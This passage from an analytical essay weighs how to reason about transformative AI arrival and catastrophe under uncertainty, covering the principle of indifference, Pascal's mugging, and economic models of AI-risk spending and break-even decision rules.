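A natural repair is to divide the possibilities as finely as we can before treating them as equally likely. Two coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, and treating these results as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/3. Anyone who has studied coin tossing will split "one head" into two cases, according to which coin shows it, and give each of the four cases 1/4. Norton points out that this is correct only if somebody tossed both coins fairly and independently. If the coins are in a collector's display case, the collector may well have placed one heads up and the other tails up to show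 both sides.

Often there is no finest division. Colours form a continuous range, and dividing it into equal steps requires choosing a scale, because equal spans of wavelength are not equal spans of frequency. The earlier example of waiting times and speeds of progress produced both 11% and 56% for the same reason.

Norton keeps one part of the principle, which is that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them. He rejects the assumption that a probability can always express this equal treatment. Suppose we are completely ignorant about when transformative AI will arrive, and write I for the support that we give to any statement about it. "This century" gets I and "next century" gets I. "This century or next" also gets I, because we are just as ignorant about that. If I were a probability, the chances of separate centuries would add up:

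I = I + I, so I = 0

But "neither this century nor next" gets I as well, and the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1:

I + I = 1, so I = 1/2

No number satisfies both equations. Complete ignorance is therefore not a probability of 50%, or any other probability.

Alexander could reply that nobody is completely ignorant about AI, and his case against Cowen doesn't need the 50% rule. He is right that anyone who gives a low figure has to argue for it, as long as the same applies to a middling one. The forecasts in his later Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*, draw on evidence, including METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

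### Who has to prove what?

People who doubt that transformative AI will arrive this century often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Probability theory gives this maxim a precise form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

If a claim starts with a probability of one in 1,000, raising it even to 50% takes evidence that is about 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. How strong the evidence must be therefore depends on the starting probability, which people who cite the maxim rarely state.

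In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to work out what starting point could justify the reaction that such forecasts are "too wild", a reaction Karnofsky also had at first. Karnofsky suggests that people usually react this way because some simple way of looking at a claim makes it seem very unlikely. For example, when a founder says that a start-up will be the next Google, we remember how few of the many start-ups become anything like Google.

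For AI, the simple view is that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. Depending on the definition of "human", people have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If our future is as long as our past, the total is 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, so a century picked at random has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below one in 10 million.

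Karnofsky replies that this century is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. The first programmable electronic computer is less than a century old. Karnofsky also thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will found a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%, more than 100 times higher, and accepts that other evidence has to justify the difference. The facts about growth also apply to a period much longer than this century, since growth could slow in any of the next 80.

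But "this is the most important century" is a different claim from "transformative AI will arrive this century". Karnofsky gives them different probabilities. The figure of about two thirds by 2100 was for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. If it arrives, Karnofsky sees at least a 50% chance that people will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, Karnofsky sees at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over can build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years:

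2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 33%

2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

Transformative AI could arrive this century even if a greater change follows in the next, or if an earlier century mattered more because it settled which countries would be in a position to build AI. Neither possibility makes AI less likely to arrive by 2100, so the argument from the number of centuries doesn't apply to arrival, and the starting probabilities for arrival are much higher.

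| Claim | Starting probability | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true, to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| This is the most important of 100,000 centuries | 0.001% | About 100,000 |
| This is the most important of 1,000 centuries | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| This century will bring a change as large as farming or industry, given two in the last 100 centuries | 2% | 49 |
| AGI will arrive by 2100, on Davidson's central estimate from minimal information | 20% | 4 |

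Even the heavier burdens can be easy to meet. Any particular set of six numbers in a lottery with 49 balls has about a one in 14 million chance of winning. Yet nearly everyone would believe a single newspaper report that those numbers had won, because newspapers seldom misprint the results. The evidence about AI is much less clear than a printed lottery result. Still, it is easy to believe that AI systems that can finish a software engineer's day of work are at least four times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2100 as in one where it doesn't, though it is harder to say whether they are 49 times as likely.

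Economic history is another reason to start with a low probability. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for more than 200 years, and AI of the kind Karnofsky describes might raise that to 100% or more. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable ground for doubting forecasts that such AI will arrive by 2036. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly sped up. One model that extends this acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, although its author advises reading the result loosely because the model doesn't fully fit even the industrial revolution. Another analysis concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible. Both studies came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead at the time. On this evidence, economic history supports neither a very low starting probability nor an early date.

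Sceptics also say that AI researchers have overpromised many times. An Open Philanthropy review that Karnofsky cites found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when high hopes for human-level AI were common among experts. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If the review is right, overoptimism about human-level AI was widespread among experts only once, early in the field's history.

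Karnofsky's broadest objection is that these reasons for doubt are too general. If people always reject the claim that their own time is uniquely important, then those who live in the most important century will wrongly reject it too. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a rule that fails in only one century out of 1,000 is still reliable. But it does show that the rule needs an exception for good evidence, so nobody can apply it without looking at the evidence.

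### Cautious forecasts and cautious plans

People who predict that AI will change little often regard their forecast as the conservative one, in the sense that it stays close to what has happened before. A conservative plan, however, leaves room for the forecast to be wrong. For example, it is prudent for the owner of a new hotel to assume half the rooms will be empty when applying for a loan, but to assume every room will be full when deciding how many fire exits to build.

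A finance ministry is in a similar position with AI. For pensions, the cautious assumption is slow progress, because it would be reckless to promise higher pensions in the expectation that AI will make the economy boom. For unemployment insurance, the cautious assumption is that AI will replace many workers quickly. The ministry can prepare for both without contradicting itself, because neither assumption is its forecast. Someone who expects little from AI this century can therefore still support precautions in case they are wrong.

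### The mayor and the volcano

Ord's essay for Forethought describes people treating uncertainty as permission to choose which outcome to plan for. In his example, a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts consider it entirely credible that it won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. Ord fears that ministers will treat AI timelines the same way. When they hear that the experts' dates range from next year to the next century, they will pick the date that requires the least of them and point out, correctly, that nobody can prove them wrong.

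The mayor will probably be lucky, since there is an 80% chance of no eruption. But a quiet year wouldn't show that ignoring the volcano was sensible, just as getting home safely doesn't show that driving drunk was sensible. Ord gives transformative AI a similar chance, about one in five, of arriving within five years. It would also be a mistake to treat a 20% chance as a certainty, as a mayor would by abandoning the town forever, or as someone does by basing every plan on the assumption that AI will transform the world by 2028.

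A more careful minister might prefer to wait until the experts know more, which can be a good policy if they learn it in time to act. The gardener in the earlier example gained by watching a trial seed before buying tickets, but only because the result came before the sale ended. Ord thinks uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are upon us, when there will be time only for hasty reactions. A government that waits until then has in effect chosen to rely on those reactions, which Ord considers among the bluntest and least effective options available.

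Cowen's claim that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more of it is the best reason to wait. Engineers can find many of the faults in AI systems only by building and testing them. This is a reason to delay measures that depend on test results, but not to delay training the people who will run the tests.

### Acting on poor knowledge

If nobody can foresee what AI will do, the effects of a policy on AI are uncertain too. Cowen doubted that American restrictions on chips would change what China could achieve in the medium term, and thought they might even speed up its progress. Ord, who is much more worried about AI, also writes that by 2035 export controls may well have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the same controls might have helped. Whether the policy is good or bad could therefore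 depend on an arrival date that nobody knows.

The danger is greater with more drastic measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, had raised the possibility of airstrikes on data centres that trained AI illegally. Cowen asked whether bombing data centres in other countries, perhaps in Beijing, would make human extinction less likely. A government that acted on a mistaken theory of AI could start a war over a danger that didn't exist. Even a peaceful ban could deprive people of new medicines, or of help with other threats to human survival. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that restricting AI could increase the risk that the restrictions are meant to reduce.

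This is a much better argument for holding back than the claim that unknown means unlikely. It doesn't imply that catastrophe is improbable, and it would still count against a harmful policy if catastrophe were likely. But it doesn't always favour inaction, because leaving AI companies alone also has effects nobody can foresee, and Cowen himself insists that things will not stay as they are. The argument is strongest against measures that coerce people or are hard to reverse, and much weaker against research or emergency planning. Even research carries some risk, because work that makes AI more reliable can also make it more profitable, which speeds up its development. Cowen funded alignment research anyway, without first settling how likely a disaster was.

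## Do very high stakes settle the matter even if the probability is unknown?

Some people argue that the stakes of transformative AI are so high that the probability hardly matters. The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would kill eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. This is a sensible way to compare risks for most decisions. It goes wrong when the stakes have no limit, because they can then be large enough to make up for any probability, however small.

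### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even for someone who doubts that God exists. Believers gain eternal happiness if they are right and lose only some worldly pleasures if they are wrong. If p is the probability that God exists and c is the cost of believing, the expected value of belief is:

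p × ∞ − c = ∞

In Pascal's wager, believing in God has an infinite expected gain whether the probability p that God exists is 50% or one in a trillion, so nobody needs to know p. But another god might exist who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. If that has any probability above zero, belief also has an infinite expected loss. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the calculation can't settle whether to believe.

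The problem also arises when the stakes are finite, as in the case Yudkowsky described in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A mugger who claims to have magical powers threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You hardly believe the threat, but the mugger can always name a larger number to offset your doubt.

Yudkowsky was worried about a common way of formalising Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely. It sets the probability of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, halving the probability for each extra binary digit. The trouble is that a short program can describe an enormous number, as the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation shows:

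3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high

Adding another arrow makes the program only slightly longer, so it might divide the probability by a hundred or so. But it makes the number of victims too large to write out in ordinary digits. The stakes therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

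Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has no weapon and has to rely on arithmetic. Bostrom's Pascal considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000, and sets no upper limit. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger can deliver whatever he promises. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, Pascal's expected gain is:

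1/10¹⁵ × 10¹⁸ = 1,000 happy days

If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger only has to raise the offer.

Philosophers call a decision-maker fanatical if they would give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is fanatical, because a prize with probability p beats a certain benefit worth v whenever the prize is worth more than v/p.

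Sometimes an expected value calculation can't be completed. For example, an action might have an endless list of ever stranger possible outcomes, in which the nth has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and a value of 3ⁿ. These add 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If some of the outcomes are good and others bad, the total may have no definite value. Almost any action has a tiny chance of causing each of them, so the same problem affects everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch.

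### How to refuse the mugger

One solution is to put a ceiling on value. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion happy lives, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance is worth at most a thousandth of a life, whatever the mugger promises. But numbers stop mattering near the ceiling. If the same limit applies to bad outcomes, someone who accepts it has to regard the deaths of two trillion people as hardly worse than the deaths of one trillion. A ceiling of a trillion lives, rather than a billion or a quadrillion, is also hard to justify.

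Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this approach while admitting that the choice of threshold remains somewhat arbitrary. Averages are a good guide for someone who makes many similar bets, but a bet that wins once in a quadrillion attempts will almost certainly never win in anyone's lifetime.

A threshold leads to inconsistent decisions, however, because people can divide a risk into pieces of any size. Suppose that crossing a road without looking adds a one-in-two-million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignores any risk below one in a million would never look. But if they cross once a day for 60 years, the total risk is about 1.1%, which they shouldn't ignore. Whether the risk exceeds the threshold depends on whether they consider each crossing separately or a lifetime of crossings together.

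The economist Robin Hanson suggested a third solution, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so if the mugger says that N lives depend on you, you should start with a probability of about 1/N that this is true. Multiplying N lives by 1/N always gives one life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

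Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss claims they have good reason to believe. Suppose that 10³⁰ people will live in the future if humanity survives, and an astronomer sees an asteroid heading for the Earth. If the astronomer starts with a probability of one in 10³⁰ that anyone could affect so many lives, a broken telescope would seem more likely than a real threat. Reaching even odds would take five independent pieces of evidence, each a million times more likely if the threat is real than if it isn't.

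Most people would probably refuse the mugger for a simpler reason. They have no more evidence for the threat than for its opposite, such as a rival magician who will kill just as many people if they do pay. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out. This argument works well against a stranger in an alley, but it requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. When the stakes are astronomical, even the slightest reason to think one is more likely decides the matter again.

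When a probability is tiny, both its size and the strength of the evidence for it matter. Astronomers have good grounds for estimating a one-in-a-million chance of an asteroid impact, but an estimate of the chance that the mugger is honest could easily be wrong by a factor of a trillion without anyone being able to tell.

### Does the case for preparing for AI have this form?

Narayanan and Kapoor think some arguments about extinction risk resemble Pascal's wager. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe people who give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born, including simulated people. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction should always be everyone's top priority. They are glad that policymakers pay little attention to reasoning with infinities, but say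 the idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

The accusation fits some arguments. In the philosopher Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about how long humanity's future might be, and on the minuscule chance that an everyday action could affect it, rather than on a claim to magical powers.

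Shulman and Thornley want governments to do much more to prevent catastrophes, but in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* they reject this reasoning as a basis for policy, arguing that it "overshoots". A government that counted every possible future life would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon remove it.

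Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a more modest argument that counts only people alive today. It holds that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify drastic measures, perhaps even stopping AI development. A probability of 1% is too large to make this argument Pascalian. They object that no sound method produced the figure, which is a criticism of the evidence rather than of giving weight to high stakes.

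In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price defends taking the stakes into account. The title refers to a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Wrongly dismissing such a danger would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it, so Price thinks the people who want to dismiss it have the heavier burden of proof.

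Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. Price treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity. The *Challenger* disaster shows how far official estimates can be from such a standard. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, but the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100.

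If the acceptable probability of a disaster keeps falling as the possible disaster grows, the rule eventually prohibits everything. An airliner carries perhaps 200 people, and the world's population is 40 million times larger. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion, the chance of an AI disaster could be no higher than one in 400 trillion, which nobody could demonstrate for any new technology. Price doesn't ask for this, and it would be unreasonable, because AI could also benefit far more people than one flight does. The rule is a good reason to investigate a danger, but anyone deciding how much to sacrifice also has to consider what the sacrifice would achieve.

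Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to the rule, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". People also take precautions against much smaller risks, and nobody calls them fanatics. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, airliners can land safely on one engine, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because of an engine failure. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off, even though a pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely.

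However, a mugger can also exploit a disaster that is likely. Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to turn it away by magic in return for your wallet. He can truthfully say that the disaster is not improbable, but you should still keep your wallet, because there is almost no chance that giving it to him will make a difference. Whether an argument is Pascalian therefore depends on how likely the proposed action is to change the outcome, which can be very unlikely even when the disaster is probable.

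This is also an important difference between AI and *Challenger*. The shuttle's seals were dangerous in cold weather, so NASA could have removed that danger by waiting for a warmer day. Once the managers knew the probability of failure, they knew roughly what a delay would achieve, whereas nobody has a similar estimate of what a year of AI safety research would achieve.

### What one person's work might be worth

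The calculation below uses invented figures. Suppose that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if it does. Suppose also that, if the catastrophe would otherwise happen, one person's career has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. The chance that this person saves the world is:

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.000001 = 0.000000025, or 2.5 in 100 million

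With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

0.000000025 × 8,000,000,000 = 200

Now suppose that a joint effort reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1% of its current level, from 2.5% to 2.475%. The expected number of lives saved is:

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 2,000,000

The two results agree if 10,000 people take part in the joint effort, since each then accounts for 200 of the two million lives. Ignoring tiny probabilities again gives inconsistent advice here. The whole group has a one-in-4,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each member has a one-in-40-million chance. Someone who ignores anything below one in 10 million would approve of the project but advise every member to leave it. Similarly, voters together are certain to decide an election, even though each voter in an electorate of 10 million has only between a one-in-10-million and a one-in-a-million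 chance of deciding a close result.

All three probabilities are poorly known, some more so than others. The table varies each one over an illustrative range while keeping the other two fixed.

| Probability | Figure used | Range | Expected lives saved by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives this century | 50% | 20% to 90% | 80 to 360 |
| Catastrophe, given arrival | 5% | 1% to 50% | 40 to 2,000 |
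| One person's work prevents it | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 to 20,000 |

The chance of making a difference is by far the least known. Forecasters regularly publish estimates of arrival and catastrophe, but hardly anyone estimates how much a particular career or research grant would change the outcome. One in a million is not obviously too high, because few people run the leading AI companies and governments, and many researchers or officials know someone who knows one of them. But that figure may still be wrong, and the chance surely differs enormously between a senior official and a student who has yet to choose a subject.

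The work could also do harm. As well as speeding up AI development, it might lead to a badly designed treaty that favours the least careful developer. In the example, AI arrives safely with a probability of 47.5%, which is 19 times the 2.5% probability of arrival followed by catastrophe. There are thus many more cases in which a mistake could cause a disaster than cases in which good work could prevent one. If the person had just a one-in-19-million chance of turning a safe arrival into a catastrophe, the expected harm would cancel all 200 lives:

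0.475 × 1/19,000,000 = 0.000000025

A person considering this work should therefore spend some effort finding out whether it helps, instead of only refining their estimate of the danger.

The example counts only people alive now, so it doesn't rely on astronomical stakes. If it also included 10³⁰ future people, it would become a Pascal's mugging. Even if the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe were a trillion times smaller, at one in 10¹⁸, the expected number of lives saved would be 25 billion, about three times the current population. Realistic doubts about the person's influence would then not change the conclusion.

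### Spending to protect people alive today

Economists have asked how much a society should spend on safety if it values lives as governments already do. American agencies commonly value a statistical life at about $10 million, based on how much people pay to avoid small risks of death or how much extra pay they demand to accept them. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

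Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model on this basis. It starts from a comparison with covid. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the pandemic in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected, although Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. In the model, AI may kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period. People can spend part of their income each year on reducing the risk, and they give no weight to future generations. If they spend x, the risk is:

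δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

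| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | Nothing |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

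The answer falls to zero at low risks because the first dollar has to do more good than its owner could get by spending it on something else. Jones gives an approximate test for this. People should spend something if the following product is greater than 1:

effectiveness of a year's GDP × years available × willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is what people would give to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case it is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Because willingness to pay is proportional to the risk, the product falls to 1, the break-even point, when the risk is about 0.33%. Without Jones's approximation, the break-even risk is about 0.24%. In this model, a society should therefore spend nothing if the risk is 0.2%, but more than 8% of its income if the risk is 0.5%.

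The 1% in the model is the chance that AI arrives within the period and then causes a catastrophe. If AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrived, the total would be 1% with a 50% probability of arrival, but only 0.2% with a 10% probability. The break-even probability of arrival would be about 12%. Two governments that agreed on how dangerous AI is could therefore reach opposite conclusions about spending if they disagreed about how likely it was to arrive within ten years.

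Jones deals with uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending falls to 13%. The results therefore depend heavily on the range chosen, and nobody knows the right range. The averages are also not quite a recommendation, because each run gives the best policy for someone who knows all the figures in that run, whereas a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them.

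In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that optimal spending should be at least 1% of America's GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but admitted "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is". He also said that action is worthwhile because the risk is "there and not zero" and life is so valuable. Under the model's baseline assumptions, however, a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending, even though it is not zero. The probability still matters because a value of $10 million per life, though high, is finite.

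### What the money would buy, and what extinction would cost

In a discussion of Jones's paper, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks what safety spending would consist of. People knew how to reduce covid infections, and could see what they gave up by staying at home. Many proposed AI safety measures would also slow development, so it is hard to separate their cost from the cost of having less AI. Lashkari also compares Jones's figures with American spending on climate change, which is about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP even though climate change is a more predictable threat.

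Lashkari and the economist Judith Chevalier both question whether extinction is simply the sum of eight billion individual deaths. People who care about humanity's survival for its own sake would consider it worse than that. But Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds that governments behave as if it were less bad. By Chevalier's rough estimate, American programmes to find and deflect asteroids lowered each American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of about $3 billion. For a population of 340 million:

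340,000,000 × 0.000012 ≈ 4,080 expected lives

$3 billion / 4,080 ≈ $0.74 million per life

This is about a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would allow for a risk ten years away. The public doesn't seem to oppose the spending. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on an unlikely disaster is high enough, and that countries may leave the cost to others because everyone benefits when one of them deflects an asteroid. Both problems would be worse for AI, where even the probability is in dispute and countries can gain economically by being less careful. Low spending on asteroids therefore suggests that governments won't spend anything like 8% of GDP on AI risk, but it doesn't prove that Jones has overvalued lives.

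Shulman and Thornley make a smaller proposal, covering nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They estimate that a package of measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, which might include up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume it would cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years.

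On these cautious assumptions about the value of life and discounting, the whole package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600. If the AI measures cost $10 billion, they would pay for themselves by preventing a catastrophe in one case out of about 65,000. That is a much easier test than Jones's 15.8% of GDP, and it requires no estimate of the total risk from AI, as long as the risk is large enough to be reduced by that much. But Shulman and Thornley don't measure the effect of the package. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with the available evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider this a modest claim, and it probably is for the package as a whole, though much of the evidence concerns pandemics, for which people already know how to make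 vaccines and protective equipment.

### When vast stakes favour taking the risk

High stakes can also be an argument for building AI as fast as possible. If extinction would be terrible because the future could be wonderful, then the possibility that AI might make the future far richer also deserves a lot of weight. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Their planner cares about the whole future, unlike the people in Jones's baseline model, but gives less weight to later years.

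They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), it takes over important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The total probability is:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Someone who gives every step a 50% chance gets a total of 19%. Someone who is certain such AI will arrive, but gives a 30% chance to a takeover, 30% to bad goals from the start and 50% to later failure, gets 20%. The two would appear to agree if they published only their totals, although the first thinks such AI may never arrive. Growiec and Prettner chose these figures as illustrations because they knew of no experts who had estimated the steps separately.

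The planner's decision depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra wealth. Growiec and Prettner measure the value of consumption C with a standard formula:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The larger θ is, the less an extra dollar is worth to someone who is already rich. Value has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1) if θ is above 1, and no ceiling otherwise. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of consumption. The table uses assumed economic growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and an assumed discount rate of 3% a year for the planner.

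| θ | Does value have a ceiling? | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | No | 45% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% |
| 2 | Yes | About 0.001% |

The top row is Pascal's mugging with AI companies in the mugger's role. When θ is 0.7, the value of consumption eventually grows by 9% a year, faster than the 3% discount reduces it, so the future with AI has infinite value. The planner would accept a 99.99% chance of extinction for the remaining chance of limitless wealth. A ceiling on value prevents this by limiting what the planner could gain from the gamble. The ceiling therefore leads to more caution here, although it made extinction less important in the argument about future lives by limiting what humanity could lose.

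Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which is close to many estimates of how people behave. With that value, the planner would build AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. This limit applies to the risk if AI takes over, so it doesn't depend on the probability that AI arrives. But changing θ from 1 to 2 lowers the limit by a factor of about 40,000, and economists disagree about θ even for ordinary decisions. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether a number that describes how individuals spread their spending over time also describes how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

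They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger entirely. With θ at 1, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even if p₃ and p₄ were only 1% each, with later failure coming after 50 years, the planner would give up 25%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. They may well be right, but these percentages are what the planner would give up for guaranteed safety, which no research programme can offer. To set a budget from them, a government would also need to know how much a given amount of research lowers the risk. Jones has to assume a value for this, and Shulman and Thornley ask their readers to judge it.

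## Which decision rules work without a single probability?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for transformative AI to arrive before 2035. If it does and the government hasn't prepared, the country will lose an average of $100 billion, allowing for the chance that AI arrives early and does little harm. Preparing costs $10 billion, whether or not AI arrives early, and cuts the average loss from an early arrival to $30 billion. The government's advisers agree only that the probability of an early arrival is between 2% and 60%. All these figures are invented for illustration.

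The government has a set of probabilities, containing every value that the evidence allows. With a single probability, it could choose the option with the lower expected loss, but preparing has the lower expected loss under some values in the set and not under others. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for this situation, and the rules sometimes lead to opposite choices.

### The break-even probability

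Write p for the probability that AI arrives early. In billions of dollars, the expected losses are:

Unprepared: 100p

Prepared: 10 + 30p

Preparing and not preparing are equally good when 70p = 10, which gives a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. Above that, preparing is better. An adviser who says 20% and another who says 55% disagree a lot about AI, but both should advise the government to prepare.

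A doctor who has to choose between watching a patient and operating at once has the same kind of problem, as Dominitz and Manski explain in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026). In general:

break-even probability = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + net benefit of acting when it is needed)

If the government prepares and AI doesn't arrive early, it loses 10. If AI arrives early, preparation reduces the country's total loss from 100 to 40, a net benefit of 60, so the formula gives 10/(10 + 60) = 10/70.

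The government doesn't need a special rule when the break-even probability lies outside the range. If an early arrival would cost $1 trillion and preparation still removed 70% of the loss, the break-even probability would be 1.4%, and even the most sceptical adviser would favour preparing. If an early arrival would cost only $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 71%, and even the most worried adviser would oppose preparing.

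If the break-even probability is 14% and the probability could be anywhere from 2% to 60%, neither option is better across the whole range. This is usually the case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the remark that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

### Using a best guess anyway

A Bayesian would tell the government to form a best guess and minimise the expected loss. At 31%, the midpoint of the range, the expected loss is 31 without preparation and 19.3 with it, so the government should prepare. Because the expected losses are linear in p, only the average value of p matters. The government therefore only has to judge whether that average is above 14%, without settling how likely each value in the range is.

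That judgement can depend on how the government combines its advice. If one adviser says 2% and another says 60%, the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 14.9%. The expected losses are then nearly equal, at 14.9 without preparation and 14.5 with it. If the first adviser said 1% instead, the same method would give 11%, and the government would not prepare. The plain average would favour preparing in both cases.

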